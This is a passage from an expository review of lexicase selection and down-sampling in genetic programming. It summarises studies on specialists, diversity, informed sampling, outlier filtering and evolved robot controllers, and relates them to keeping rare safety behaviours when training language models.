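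*Benchmarking Parent Selection for Program Synthesis by Genetic Programming* (Helmuth and Abdelhady, 2020) compared 21 selection methods on 12 of these exercises. Methods based on lexicase selection took the top ten places in the average ranking, which covered ten of the exercises. Standard lexicase selection had an average rank of 6.2, fitness sharing 15.1 and tournament selection 15.2. A variant that averages over small batches of cases and then filters on the batches ranked 8.8, between the standard method and the fully averaged ones. Only some of the differences between individual methods were statistically significant, but the overall pattern is clear. The best method used only a sample of the cases in each round, which saves computing time but can leave out a rare case.

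### Removing the specialists

An unusual family tree led researchers to suspect that specialists were responsible for these results. In a run on the exercise Replace Space with Newline, the first round with any solution contained 45 of them, all children of the same parent. That parent had been in the worst quarter of its population by total error, and the grandparent had been close to the bottom. Tournament selection would very probably have selected neither.

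Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector tested this suspicion in *Lexicase Selection of Specialists* (2019) and extended the work in *On the Importance of Specialists for Lexicase Selection* (2020). They contrast specialists with generalists, which do about equally well on every case. In their example, the target is $x_1^2 - x_2$ and there are three cases. A generalist has errors of 7, 12 and 8.5, which total 27.5. A specialist has an error of only 0.01 on the third case, but it is off by 103 on the first and crashes on the second, which carries a penalty of a million. Judged by total error, the specialist looks hopeless, even though it may contain part of the right formula.

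Their main experiment kept candidates like this from becoming parents. In each round they ranked the population by total error, discarded every candidate ranked below a cutoff, and chose parents from the rest by lexicase or tournament selection. They varied the share kept from 10% to 100% and repeated the experiment on eight of the textbook exercises.

Stricter filtering was associated with statistically significantly fewer successful runs on all eight exercises with lexicase selection, but on only two with tournament selection. Even when the filter left only the best 10% of candidates, tournament selection did significantly worse on just one exercise.

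The tournament runs are a weak control, though, because tournament selection rarely picks the candidates that the filter removes. A tournament of seven selects a parent from the worse half of the population only if all seven entrants come from that half, and the probability of that is (1/2)⁷, or 0.8%. In the actual runs the figure was 3.3%, because many candidates had tied totals. Lexicase selection took 7.9% of its parents from the worse half. Most of its parents were therefore better than the median by total error, but filtering out the others still lowered the success rate.

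Ranking by total error is a crude way to find specialists, because candidates that are bad at everything also rank poorly. This is less of a problem here because lexicase selection only picks candidates with the best score on at least one case, so the parents the filter removed were good at something.

The benefit of specialists also depended on how parents produced children. In 2020, Helmuth and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer kind of mutation, which inserts and deletes instructions in a copy of a single parent. Success rates rose, and the filter now did significant harm on five exercises but had little or no effect on the other three. Better mutation may make lost abilities easier to rebuild, so that preserving them matters less.

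Another experiment tested whether a selection method can use specialists and still add up errors. To pick each parent, Helmuth and colleagues drew a random subset of the cases, about a tenth of them on average. They summed the errors of every candidate in the population on that subset and chose the candidate with the lowest sum. A specialist can be chosen if the subset contains the cases it is good at. The table shows successes out of 100 on six of the 11 exercises they tried.

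| Exercise | Tournament | Sum over a random subset | Lexicase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace Space with Newline | 41 | 88 | 87 |
| Last Index of Zero | 30 | 63 | 62 |
| Syllables | 2 | 46 | 38 |
| Negative to Zero | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| String Lengths Backwards | 27 | 62 | 94 |
| X-Word Lines | 0 | 1 | 61 |

Summing over a small subset of cases was significantly better than tournament selection on eight of the 11 exercises. Lexicase selection was significantly better than the subset method on four, and never significantly worse. So a method can get much of the benefit while averaging over a few cases at a time, as long as the cases keep changing.

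Selection also has to compare all the candidates. When Helmuth and colleagues applied the subset method to tournaments of seven, its advantage over ordinary tournaments disappeared. In a population of 1,000, each candidate enters only about seven of every thousand tournaments, so a specialist is rarely present when the cases it does well on are used. Ordinary gradient training also averages over small random batches, but it trains only one model, so there are no other candidates for a batch to favour.

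### Diversity and hyperselection

Lexicase selection also produces more varied populations, which might be a simpler explanation for its success. Researchers usually measure behavioural diversity, the share of distinct output patterns in the population. If 1,000 programs produce 400 different sets of outputs on the test cases, the diversity is 40%. Helmuth, McPhee and Spector (2015) concluded in *Lexicase Selection for Program Synthesis* that lexicase selection increases diversity and that this helps explain its usefulness for evolving programs.

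Diversity alone is not enough to solve a problem, because programs can all be wrong in different ways. In the 2014 word-count runs, diversity stayed above 65% under every method after the first few rounds, but only lexicase selection ever solved the problem. On the algebra problems, fitness sharing with tournaments of three had the most diverse populations for the first 15 to 25 rounds, but it succeeded in only 43% of runs on the first algebra, compared with 73% for tournaments of ten.

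Novelty search is a stronger counterexample. It rewards candidates for behaving differently, whether or not they do well. According to Helmuth and colleagues, an earlier study found that novelty search produced more diversity than lexicase selection but solved significantly fewer problems. In the ranking by Helmuth and Abdelhady, it ranked just above choosing parents at random.

The filter experiment only partly separates the two explanations. On the Vector Average exercise, removing candidates with poor totals made the population more diverse, but success still fell. On the other seven exercises, the filter reduced both diversity and success, so the loss of diversity may explain part of the drop in success. *Specialization and elitism in lexicase and tournament selection*, a 2018 precursor to these experiments, already discusses the suggestion that specialists matter and not just diversity.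 Spector and colleagues argue that diversity helps when it reflects the different challenges in the test cases. That fits the evidence, although none of these experiments tests it directly.

Lexicase selection sometimes reduces diversity sharply. This can happen through hyperselection, in which one candidate parents many, or even nearly all, of the next round's candidates, usually because it is elite on most of the cases. Geiger and colleagues report that populations under lexicase selection can recover their diversity after such a crash, but that researchers have not seen this with tournament selection. Helmuth and colleagues call hyperselection a benign side effect because it had no significant influence on success in earlier experiments. They add that a group of candidates with identical results might dominate in the same way, which those experiments did not examine.

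### How long a specialist lasts

A specialist that is the only elite candidate on one of $n$ cases wins whenever that case comes first, even if another candidate dominates the rest. Being elite on further cases can only help it. For a specialist with no other strengths, the probability that $N$ selections all miss it is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{N} \approx e^{-N/n}$$

The table applies this to 200 cases, assuming that each selected parent has one child (so the number of selections equals the population size) and that every child inherits the specialist's ability.

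| Selections per round | Chance of losing the specialist in one round | Average number of rounds until loss | Chance of lasting 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 1.1 | practically 0 |
| 100 | 61% | 1.7 | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 150 | 13% |
| 2,000 | 0.004% | about 23,000 | 99% |

With 1,000 candidates, a specialist that depends on a single case has a 0.7% risk of disappearing in each round. Most runs on the textbook exercises could last up to 300 rounds, so such a specialist would probably disappear before the end. Doubling the population nearly removes the risk. A population of twenty language models would usually lose one in the first round.

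Tournament selection is much less likely to select the specialist. If the specialist ranks 750th of 1,000 by total error, a tournament of seven has about a 0.00017% chance of selecting it. Over 1,000 tournaments, the chance of selecting it at least once is still only 0.2%.

The calculation also assumes that scores are noise-free, that every case is available in every round, that each selection uses a fresh random order and that all candidates compete. Perfect inheritance is probably the least realistic assumption. If a child keeps the ability with probability $h$, the chance of losing it in one round is $(1-h/n)^N$. With $h = 1/2$, 200 cases and 1,000 selections, this is 8%, and the ability lasts about 12 rounds on average instead of 150. But mutation may recreate a lost ability, and losing a specialist does no harm if a better candidate has acquired the same ability.

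Adding test cases for a behaviour can help as much as enlarging the population. Suppose a developer replaces the single rare case with ten different tests of the same behaviour, for a total of 209 cases, and only the specialist passes any of the ten. Its chance of winning a selection rises to 10/209. With 100 selections per round, the risk of losing the specialist in a round is 0.7%, the same as with one case and 1,000 selections.

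The number of test cases therefore acts as a kind of weight, even without averaging, because adding many near-duplicates of ordinary cases makes a rare case less likely to come first. Experiments on artificial test problems are consistent with this. Larger populations kept more specialists, but heavy duplication among the cases could make specialists harder to keep even in large populations.

### Cases that contradict each other

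In the programming exercises, the tests don't conflict, because a correct program passes them all. Safety cases may conflict, at least for the candidates that a search can reach. Shahbandegan and Dolson studied an extreme version of this problem, in which the objectives contradict each other as strongly as possible. Using a mathematical model, they found that lexicase selection was robust to such conflicts at suitable population sizes.

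The survival calculation suggests why population size matters. Suppose there are ten cases and each candidate can be best on only one of them. With 20 selections per round, each of the ten behaviours has a 12% chance of disappearing, so the population loses more than one per round on average. Raising the number of selections to 100 cuts that chance to 0.003%. A large enough population can keep all ten behaviours for a long time, but no single candidate will ever combine them.

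The same happens in the earlier example of 999 harmless prompts and one harmful prompt, if no candidate can tell them apart. One candidate answers everything and another refuses everything. Lexicase selection picks the first 99.9% of the time and the second 0.1% of the time. With 1,000 selections, there is a 37% chance that it never picks the refusing candidate. Selecting on the average would practically always drop that candidate. But keeping it doesn't solve the problem, because neither candidate is fit for use. The population only benefits if variation produces a candidate that can tell the harmful prompt from the others.

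### From specialists to one complete program

A developer usually wants to deploy one model, but a population can contain every desired behaviour without any single candidate having them all. Spector drew this distinction in 2012, when he contrasted lexicase selection with ensemble methods, which combine several models. He wanted a single program, although it might reuse some of its code for different tasks.

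In the word-count runs, lexicase selection kept diversity above 93% after the first ten rounds, but 189 of 200 runs ended without a program that passed both the training tests and the withheld ones.

How specialists turn into complete programs is still poorly understood. Helmuth and colleagues left the question open in 2020 because the answer depends on how children differ from their parents as well as on selection. On many of their exercises, the parents that lexicase selection chose had better total errors as a run went on. Helmuth and colleagues suspect that the search often settles on one or more promising programs and refines them, but they note that the successful runs had ended by then, so the later figures come only from the harder runs.

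The newer mutation changes a copy of one parent instead of combining two, and it still produced the best results on these exercises at the time. A search can therefore reach a complete program without merging two specialists. A single line of descent can start with a specialist and gain the missing abilities step by step, as apparently happened in the family with 45 solutions. Helmuth and colleagues suggest that methods designed to combine specialists might work even better, but they did not test any.

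If no single candidate handles every case, the developer has to compromise. Choosing the candidate with the best average score can discard the rare behaviour at the last step. Deploying several specialists together keeps it, but then something has to decide which one responds to each prompt. When a user mentions an emergency only in passing, that decision requires recognising the emergency, which most of the candidates can't do.

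## Testing on a sample of cases: computing cost, noise and lost rare cases

Larger populations keep specialists longer but need more computing time. In a typical experiment with evolved programs, 1,000 candidates are each run on 200 cases in each of 300 rounds, for a total of 60 million program runs. Many researchers save computing time by using only a sample of the cases in each round. This often makes the search more successful, but it can also remove the protection lexicase selection gives to rare cases.

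### What selection costs

Lexicase selection and tournament selection on the full average both need $NT$ tests per round to score $N$ candidates on $T$ cases. A tournament compares candidates' total scores, so choosing $N$ parents takes on the order of $NT$ steps, most of them additions to compute the totals. Lexicase selection may have to look at every candidate's score on every case to choose a single parent, so choosing $N$ parents can take on the order of $N^2T$ steps. For 1,000 candidates and 200 cases, that is 200 million steps instead of 200,000.

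The actual running time is usually much shorter because, as La Cava and colleagues point out, the pool tends to shrink to one candidate well before the cases run out. If each case halves the pool, ten cases reduce 1,000 candidates to one, and choosing that parent takes about 2,000 comparisons instead of 200,000. According to the survey by Geiger and colleagues, a 2022 analysis showed that the expected time in very diverse populations is on the order of $N(N+T)$, or 1.2 million steps in this example. Candidates with identical scores cause the long searches, because no case can separate them. Grouping them beforehand, with one member representing each group, saves this time without changing any candidate's chance of selection.

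Calculating each candidate's selection probability once and then drawing all the parents using those probabilities would be faster still, but Dolson proved that this calculation is NP-hard. La Cava and colleagues give a worst-case running time of $T^N$ steps for their recursive formula. Lexicase selection doesn't need these probabilities because it only runs the filter, though some faster methods approximate them.

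For language models, filtering twenty models on 1,000 prompts would require at most 400,000 comparisons of stored numbers per round, which a computer finishes almost at once. Generating and judging the 20,000 responses would take far more computation. A developer who only wants an average can estimate it from a few hundred prompts, but a model's results on those prompts may not show how it handles a rare safety case that is not among them.

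### Random samples

Hernandez, Lalejini and colleagues (2019), in *Random subsampling improves performance in lexicase selection*, studied random down-sampling, the simplest way to reduce scoring. At the start of each round, the algorithm draws a new random subset of the cases and scores the candidates only on those. It reshuffles this subset each time it selects a parent. With a 10% sample, the same number of program runs allows ten times as many rounds or a population ten times as large.

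Testing on a sample of cases can make lexicase selection succeed much more often. Boldi, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Informed Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection*, ran lexicase selection 100 times on each of eight programming exercises with a budget of 60 million program executions. Using 5% of the cases per round instead of all of them raised the number of successful runs from 13 to 64 on Fizz Buzz and from 34 to 93 on Small or Large. Helmuth and Spector (2021), in *Problem-solving benefits of down-sampled lexicase selection*, attribute such gains to the search examining more candidates with the same amount of computation, even though it tests each one on fewer cases.

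A rare case, however, is absent from a 10% random sample in 90% of rounds. The specialist in the earlier example is the only candidate to pass one of 200 cases and has no other strengths. With 1,000 selections per round and no sampling, its risk of disappearing in a round was 0.7%. With a random sample of 20 cases, the risk rises to 90%, because the specialist has no protection when its case is missing.

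Sampling doesn't change how often the specialist becomes a parent on average. Without sampling, it wins an average of 5 of 1,000 selections in every round, while with sampling it wins an average of 50 in the one round out of ten that includes its case and none in the other nine. But a candidate that wins no selections in one round is gone from the next, so the specialist is lost the first time its case is left out of the sample.

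The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes the specialist has no other strengths. A candidate that also does well on common cases can survive rounds that leave out the rare case. Its descendants may still lose the rare ability through mutation, since nothing selects against that loss until the case is sampled again.

Boldi, Lalejini and colleagues (2023), in *A Static Analysis of Informed Down-Samples*, measured this kind of loss in an artificial population of 1,000 candidates in ten equal groups. Each group passed its own 20 of the 200 cases and failed the rest. They repeated selection for 300 rounds without mutation, so a group could disappear only if selection missed all of its members. Lexicase selection on all the cases kept every group in all 20 repetitions. Random sampling lost substantially more groups, and smaller samples lost them faster. Such losses are expected because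 a random sample of 10 cases contains none of a given group's 20 cases about 34% of the time.

A standard measure of diversity may not reveal such losses. *Characterizing the Effects of Random Subsampling on Lexicase Selection* (Ferguson, Hernandez and colleagues, 2020) found no evidence that random sampling made the programs' behaviour less varied, but did find that it made specialists harder to keep.

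In *An Exploration of Exploration* (2021), Hernandez, Lalejini and Ofria tested how well selection methods search many paths at once. Their artificial problem has 100 upward paths that look alike at first but end at different heights, so the only way to find a path's height is to follow it. Lexicase selection explored better than tournament selection, but testing on only a random sample of cases made its exploration worse.

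An alternative called cohort lexicase selection did less damage. It randomly divides both the candidates and the cases into groups and tests each group of candidates on one group of cases. Every case is therefore used in every round, but only on some of the candidates. With ten groups and five copies of the specialist, the chance that none of the copies meets the rare case is about 59%, compared with a 90% chance that a random sample leaves the case out for everyone. Having several copies lowers the risk, but 59% per round is still far too high for a behaviour that must survive hundreds of rounds.

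A developer who knows which cases are rare and important could include them in every sample. The table gives the specialist's risk of disappearing in one round, under the same assumptions as before.

| Selections per round | All 200 cases | 20 random cases | 20 cases, always including the rare one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 94% | 36% |
| 100 | 61% | 90% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 90% | practically 0 |

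Including the rare case in every sample protects it better than using all 200 cases, because it competes with only 19 others for first place. With 20 selections and a sample of five cases, the risk of losing the specialist would fall to about 1%. This could matter for language models, where populations have to be small. However, the specialist also takes up a larger share of the parents, one in 20 instead of one in 200. Reserved places run out quickly if there are many rare safety cases, and they don't protect against a danger that nobody has written a test for.

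### Choosing the sample by what the cases distinguish

Boldi, Briesch and colleagues proposed informed down-sampling to pick a varied sample of cases without anyone having to label the important ones. The method assumes that two cases test much the same thing if the same candidates pass both.

1. Every few rounds, pick a small random share of the parents, such as 10 out of 1,000, and run them on all the cases.
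2. For each case, record which of these parents passed it.
3. For each pair of cases, count the parents that passed one but not the other. This count is the distance between the two cases.
4. In each round, start a new sample with one case chosen at random.
5. For every case not yet in the sample, find its distance to the nearest case that is. Add the case for which this distance is largest, breaking ties at random.
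6. Repeat step 5 until the sample is full, then run lexicase selection on it.

In the example that Boldi and colleagues give, six candidates have taken five cases.

| | Cand. 1 | Cand. 2 | Cand. 3 | Cand. 4 | Cand. 5 | Cand. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Case 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Case 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Case 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

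If the sample starts with case 1, case 3 is added next, because five of the six candidates have different results on these two cases. Case 2 is added third, because its results differ from those on each of the first two cases for at least three candidates. Case 4 differs from case 1 for only two candidates and case 5 for none, so both are left out.

The extra tests take little computation. Within the same computing budget, random 5% samples allow 6,000 rounds, and informed ones allow 5,888 if the algorithm updates the distances every ten rounds. The table shows how many of 100 runs succeeded for a system called PushGP, using counts reprinted by Spector and colleagues. In the last column, the algorithm measured the distances on the whole population in every round, which cancelled out the computation saved by sampling and left only 300 rounds.

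| Exercise | All cases, 300 rounds | Random 5%, 6,000 rounds | Informed 5%, 5,888 rounds | Informed 5%, 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count Odds | 24 | 25 | 100 | 43 |
| Find Pair | 5 | 27 | 32 | 9 |
| Fizz Buzz | 13 | 64 | 94 | 2 |
| Fuel Cost | 41 | 72 | 85 | 1 |
| Greatest Common Divisor | 20 | 74 | 67 | 4 |
| Grade | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Scrabble Score | 8 | 8 | 64 | 6 |
| Small or Large | 34 | 93 | 69 | 37 |

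Informed sampling succeeded most clearly on Count Odds, an exercise in which the program has to count the odd numbers in a list. It succeeded in every run, while random sampling gained almost nothing from twenty times as many rounds. The informed samples kept including edge cases such as the empty list and lists with a single odd number. On most of the exercises, the method often chose the edge cases that human experts had put into the training set, although it had no information about which ones those were. This is good evidence that an algorithm can find some rare, important cases from the candidates' results alone.

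The last column shows how much the extra rounds contribute. With only 300 rounds, informed samples did far worse than the full set of cases on Fizz Buzz, Fuel Cost and Greatest Common Divisor, even though the algorithm had complete information. They did much better only on Count Odds. A good sample therefore usually guides the search less well than the full set, and it gives better results mainly because the search can run longer.

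Informed sampling did significantly worse than random sampling on the Small or Large exercise, because more of its programs passed the training cases but failed the withheld tests. When Boldi and colleagues repeated the experiments in a second system, which builds programs from a grammar, only one setting on one exercise gave a significant improvement. In that system, the informed samples for exercises that require loops were soon no better than random ones.

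Informed sampling may keep or drop a rare safety case, depending on the other cases. Suppose only one candidate in 1,000 passes it. The 10 parents used to measure the distances between cases will include that candidate only 1% of the time, so normally all of them will fail the safety case. If they pass nearly all the ordinary cases, the safety case differs from most of the others, and the algorithm will add it early. If they also fail 40 ordinary cases, all 41 look identical. The algorithm then adds one of them at random and doesn't add another until it has covered every other kind of case. The same happens when a developer has 40 different rare safety cases and the sampled parents fail them all. The algorithm treats these cases as duplicates, even if they test for unrelated dangers, until some of the sampled parents pass one and fail another.

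### Noisy scores

In regression problems, where the search looks for a formula that fits measured data, each score is a continuous error, and two formulas rarely have the same one. Usually only one candidate therefore remains after the first case, and its advantage may be tiny. Spector and colleagues point out that selection then gives little guidance toward candidates that do well on combinations of cases.

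Epsilon-lexicase selection solves this with a margin. If $e_t(n)$ is the error of candidate $n$ on case $t$, and $e_t^*$ is the lowest error on that case, the filter keeps every candidate with

$$e_t(n) \le e_t^* + \epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t = \operatorname{median}\big(\,|\mathbf{e}_t - \operatorname{median}(\mathbf{e}_t)|\,\big)$$

where $\mathbf{e}_t$ lists the errors of all candidates on the case. The margin is thus the typical distance from the middle of the group. Suppose five candidates have errors of 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25 and 2.00. The median is 0.20, and the distances from it are 0.10, 0.08, 0, 0.05 and 1.80. Their median is 0.08, so the filter keeps candidates with errors up to 0.18, which are the first two. La Cava and colleagues chose the median because a single wild error, such as 2.00, barely affects it.

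The three versions tested differ in how they calculate the best error and the margin. The static version calculates both once per round from the whole population. The semi-dynamic version takes the best error from the candidates still in the pool, and the dynamic version recalculates both as the pool shrinks. According to the survey by Geiger and colleagues, all three perform about equally well.

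With this margin, a specialist is much more likely to be selected if its advantage on a rare case is decisive than if it is slight. If 999 candidates have an error of 1 on a case and one has an error of 0, the median distance is 0, so the margin is 0 and only the specialist survives. But if the others' errors are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 and the specialist's is 0.4, the margin is about 0.25. Roughly 15% of the population then survives along with it, and later cases will probably eliminate the specialist.

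Language models add noise that this formula can't correct, because the same model can pass a prompt once and fail it the next time. Suppose a specialist handles a rare safety prompt correctly 90% of the time, while each of 999 rivals does so 1% of the time. If every candidate gives one response, about ten rivals will pass by luck. When this case comes first, those rivals stay in the pool with the specialist, and the next ordinary case will probably eliminate the specialist. The scores stay fixed for the whole round, so the same rivals will also win later selections that start with this case.

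Repeated testing would restore the difference between the specialist and its rivals. With 20 responses each, the specialist would pass about 18 times, and a rival would almost never pass more than two or three times. But scoring the prompt would take 20 times as much computation, so a developer might test the rare safety prompts repeatedly and the ordinary ones only once. Lucky passes are less of a problem in small populations. With 19 such rivals, there is an 83% chance that none would pass a single test by luck.

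Another way to reduce noise is to average over small batches of cases and filter on those averages. The survey reports that this improves performance on unseen cases, both for evolved programs and for sets of classification rules. In *Batch Tournament Selection for Genetic Programming*, De Melo, Vargas and Banzhaf (2019) held an ordinary tournament on each batch. On eight regression datasets, this method performed about as well as epsilon-lexicase selection and ran up to 25 times faster.

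Averaging over a batch brings back part of the problem with averaged reward. In a batch of ten cases, a specialist that passes only the rare one scores 0.1, while a rival that passes the other nine scores 0.9. One version of de Melo and colleagues' method may reduce this problem by sorting the cases by the errors of the best candidate so far. A rare case that this candidate fails would then be grouped with other difficult cases, where one pass can be enough to win. The specialist would still have to enter the tournament, which rarely happens in a large population.

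### Mislabelled cases and the outlier filter

A wrong label causes more trouble for lexicase selection than for averaging. If one of 200 cases is mislabelled, it comes first in one selection out of 200, as often as any correctly labelled case, and then favours the candidate that gives the wrong answer. Over 1,000 selections, that candidate has about five children on average, however badly it does on the other cases. The same error shifts an average by at most 0.5%, which seldom changes which candidate is selected. If 5% of the labels are wrong, mislabelled cases come first in about 50 of 1,000 selections.

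Lexicase selection protects a candidate that passes a test nearly all others fail, whether the candidate has learned a rare safety behaviour or a mistake. The scores alone can't distinguish the two. In safety training, if a harmless prompt were mislabelled "refuse", lexicase selection would keep a needlessly cautious model in the population. The mislabelled locksmith response that Pandit and colleagues describe shows how easily such errors arise.

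Informed sampling makes this worse because it favors unusual cases. In *ROIDS*, Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2026) tested this on regression data, using 100 points from a known curve with 5% corrupted by heavy random noise. Informed sampling selected 10% of the points at a time. It included the corrupted points far more often than the others, and one of them was in almost every sample. When the researchers also made points from one half of the curve rare, the corrupted points largely displaced those useful rare points from the samples.

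Their remedy adds one step to informed sampling. After running the sampled parents on all the cases, the algorithm calculates the mean error on each case and excludes from the sample the 5% of cases with the highest mean error. It repeats this every ten rounds, so an excluded case can return. They reason that a varied population will, on average, do worst on cases that don't follow the underlying pattern.

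The table gives the median error on clean test data over 100 runs. Lower is better, and only values in the same row are comparable. Friedman 1 to 3 are standard artificial regression problems.

| Problem | Random | Informed | ROIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve with a rare half | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Same, 5% corrupted | 0.059 | 0.160 | 0.058 |
| Friedman 1 | 4.625 | 5.824 | 5.558 |
| Same, 5% corrupted | 8.273 | 14.955 | 7.318 |
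| Friedman 2 | 98.9 | 51.3 | 78.7 |
| Same, 5% corrupted | 209.6 | 994.8 | 261.8 |
| Friedman 3 | 0.051 | 0.030 | 0.047 |
| Same, 5% corrupted | 0.060 | 0.106 | 0.068 |

ROIDS did significantly better than plain informed sampling on every corrupted problem. It was never significantly worse on clean data, though its median errors on Friedman 2 and 3 were clearly higher. It had the best average rank on six real datasets (1.7, compared with 2.5 for random and 3 for informed sampling), but only two of its six differences from informed sampling were significant. All these runs used tournament selection, so they show how the filter changes the samples but not how it would work with lexicase selection.

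This filter looks dangerous for a rare safety case. Suppose there are 200 pass-or-fail cases, so the filter bars ten, and one candidate in 1,000 passes the safety case. Ten sampled parents will almost always all fail it, which gives it the highest possible mean error. If they also all fail 39 other cases and the algorithm breaks ties at random, the safety case has a one in four chance of being barred. Once the population has learned the ordinary cases and fewer than ten others still have the maximum error, the filter bars the safety case every time, so the risk is greatest late in training.

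The barred case could return if the population got better at it, but selection no longer rewards candidates for improving on it. Even a specialist among the ten sampled parents would only lower the mean error from 1 to 0.9, which may not be enough to bring the case back.

In the experiment with the rare half of the curve, ROIDS kept sampling those points often because the population didn't do especially badly on them. The filter responds only to how badly candidates do on a case, however rare the case is. It should therefore keep a safety case that most candidates pass and exclude one that almost none of them pass, even though the second kind needs protection most. A prompt that calls for a refusal when nearly all others call for an answer also fits the researchers' description of an outlier, a case that deviates strongly from the regular pattern.

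The filter would be safer if people checked the cases it picks out. If it picks out 5% of 1,000 prompts, one person could read all 50 in an afternoon. Reviewers could then correct wrong labels and exempt valid safety cases from the filter.

### Whether sampled tournaments are enough

If sampling already makes each round focus on different cases, ordinary tournaments might work just as well as lexicase selection. Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025) tested this on regression problems in *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*. They compared epsilon-lexicase selection with tournaments of seven, using all the cases, a random 10% or an informed 10% with each method. They ran each of the six combinations 30 times per problem, with 500 candidates and 2,000 rounds per run.

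The comparison deliberately gave every combination the same number of rounds, so any advantage of a sampled search could not come from extra rounds. Earlier studies usually let sampled searches run longer, to use the tests they had saved. Here, a sampled search used only about a tenth as many tests as a search without sampling.

The researchers used the three Friedman problems, with 100 data points each, and four real datasets with between 108 and 240 points each. They trained on 70% of the points and tested on the rest. They ran the Friedman problems at noise levels of 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, adding noise only to the training data. They also varied the number of input variables in Friedman 1 from 5 to 50, though only five affect the answer.

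Without sampling, tournaments did significantly worse than epsilon-lexicase selection on Friedman 2 and 3. With either kind of sampling, the two methods did equally well at every noise level. Sampling usually improved the results or left them unchanged, even though it used far fewer tests. The exceptions were on Friedman 1, where sampling made the results slightly worse at low noise and clearly worse when all the input variables mattered.

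Sampling helped most on the larger problems. With 50 input variables, tournaments on informed samples had the lowest median error, and they also did best on the largest real dataset (124 variables). On the two smallest real datasets, epsilon-lexicase selection was slightly better and sampling made no notable difference.

Sampling gave tournaments two other advantages that researchers usually credit to lexicase selection. Their populations became almost as diverse as those under lexicase selection, and their formulas stayed much shorter. Without sampling, the formulas had been up to four times as long. Sampling also usually narrowed the gap between training and test error, especially for tournaments.

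Sampled tournaments took around 40% less time than sampled epsilon-lexicase selection. La Cava and colleagues, however, reported that epsilon-lexicase selection takes about as long as tournaments, so the saving probably depends on the software and the problem. Scoring a short formula on seven data points takes almost no time, so selection is a large part of the total. The percentage saved would be smaller for language models, because generating and judging responses would take far longer than either kind of selection.

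The evidence for sampled tournaments is strong in regression. It is less relevant to rare safety cases, because the points in each regression problem come from one underlying formula and the researchers measured success by mean squared error. That error could fall even if a search fitted one unusual point worse in order to fit the rest slightly better. The final formula was also the one with the lowest average training error.

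Geiger and colleagues limit their conclusion to regression. They cite *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) as evidence that, for evolved programs, lexicase selection still beats tournaments when both use samples. Spector and colleagues report that methods based on averaged scores seem to gain less from sampling than lexicase selection does, possibly because lexicase selection keeps a long search from settling too early on one kind of candidate. The programming exercises are closer than regression to the problem of rare safety cases, because a program that fails a single test counts as a failure.

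## Evolved robots and classifiers under unseen conditions

Keeping a rare ability through training only helps if the finished system still shows it in use, where conditions usually differ from training. They can differ in three ways. The system may meet new cases of a familiar kind, such as a medical emergency that a user describes in words no training prompt contained. The mix of cases may change, so that familiar ones come up more or less often than in training. Or a situation may arise that resembles no training case. Experiments with robots, programs and classifiers provide a good deal of evidence about new cases of a familiar kind and a little about situations unlike any training case. The argument about a changed mix rests mostly on inference.

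### Robots that climb walls

In *Lexicase Selection Outperforms Previous Strategies for Incremental Evolution of Virtual Creature Controllers* (2017), Moore and Stanton evolved controllers for a simulated four-legged robot. The robot has 20 seconds to climb over a wall and reach a target behind it. Each of 100 wall heights is one test case, and the tallest wall is about two thirds the length of the robot's legs. The score is the robot's final distance from the target. Each of the 50 candidates is a small neural network, and evolution adjusts its 336 connection weights.

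Because simulations are slow, each round used only a few randomly drawn heights, usually five or ten. To pick a parent, the algorithm drew five candidates at random and filtered them on these heights in random order, keeping any whose score was close to the best. This combines tournament and lexicase selection. It probably protects specialists less than full lexicase selection does, because a specialist can win only if it is among the five candidates drawn.

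With 250,000 simulations per method, lexicase selection beat training on the tallest wall alone and training on one random height per round, but it was not significantly better than three schedules that raised and lowered the wall in cycles. With ten heights per round and ten times as many simulations, it clearly beat those schedules, and its best robots crossed 85 of the 100 walls on average instead of 70. The extra computation may explain much of that gain.

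A year later, Moore and Stanton's *Tiebreaks and Diversity* compared lexicase selection with averaging. The averaging method tested every candidate on all 100 heights in every round and ran tournaments on the mean score. Lexicase selection with five heights per round did significantly better over 20 runs of each method, with a twentieth as many simulations. In most of the lexicase runs, the best robot could cross walls of every height.

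This is strong evidence against selecting on the full average in this task, but it does not isolate the effect of filtering. Lexicase selection also used different heights from round to round, while the averaging method always used the same 100. Moore and Stanton did not run a tournament on the mean of five random heights, which would have separated the effect of filtering from the effect of changing the heights. With evolved programs, selecting on sums over small, changing subsets of cases had given much of the benefit of lexicase selection.

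The final test also used the 100 wall heights from training. A run with five heights per round draws each height about 250 times in 5,000 rounds, so these results provide little evidence about performance on unfamiliar walls.

### New cases of a familiar kind

Moore and Stanton, in *The Limits of Lexicase Selection in an Evolutionary Robotics Task*, came closer to testing robots on heights not used in training. They drew the training heights from a band of 10, 25, 50, 75 or all 100 neighbouring heights. Depending on the run, the band moved to a new random position every round, moved less often, or stayed fixed. They then tested the robots on all 100 heights.

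Robots evolved on bands of 75 wall heights crossed about as many walls as those evolved on the full range, while robots evolved on bands of 10 or 25 heights did significantly worse. Robots in the worst settings still crossed about 60 walls on average. In runs where the band of ten heights stayed fixed, the robots must therefore have crossed about 50 or more walls of heights they had not encountered during evolution.

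The experiment measured generalization, but lexicase selection may have contributed little to it, since there was no averaging method for comparison. Low walls were easy for robots from every setting, so much of the success probably came from robots that could walk well. Genetic diversity, which Moore and Stanton had earlier suggested as a reason for lexicase selection's success, did not predict which robots generalized.

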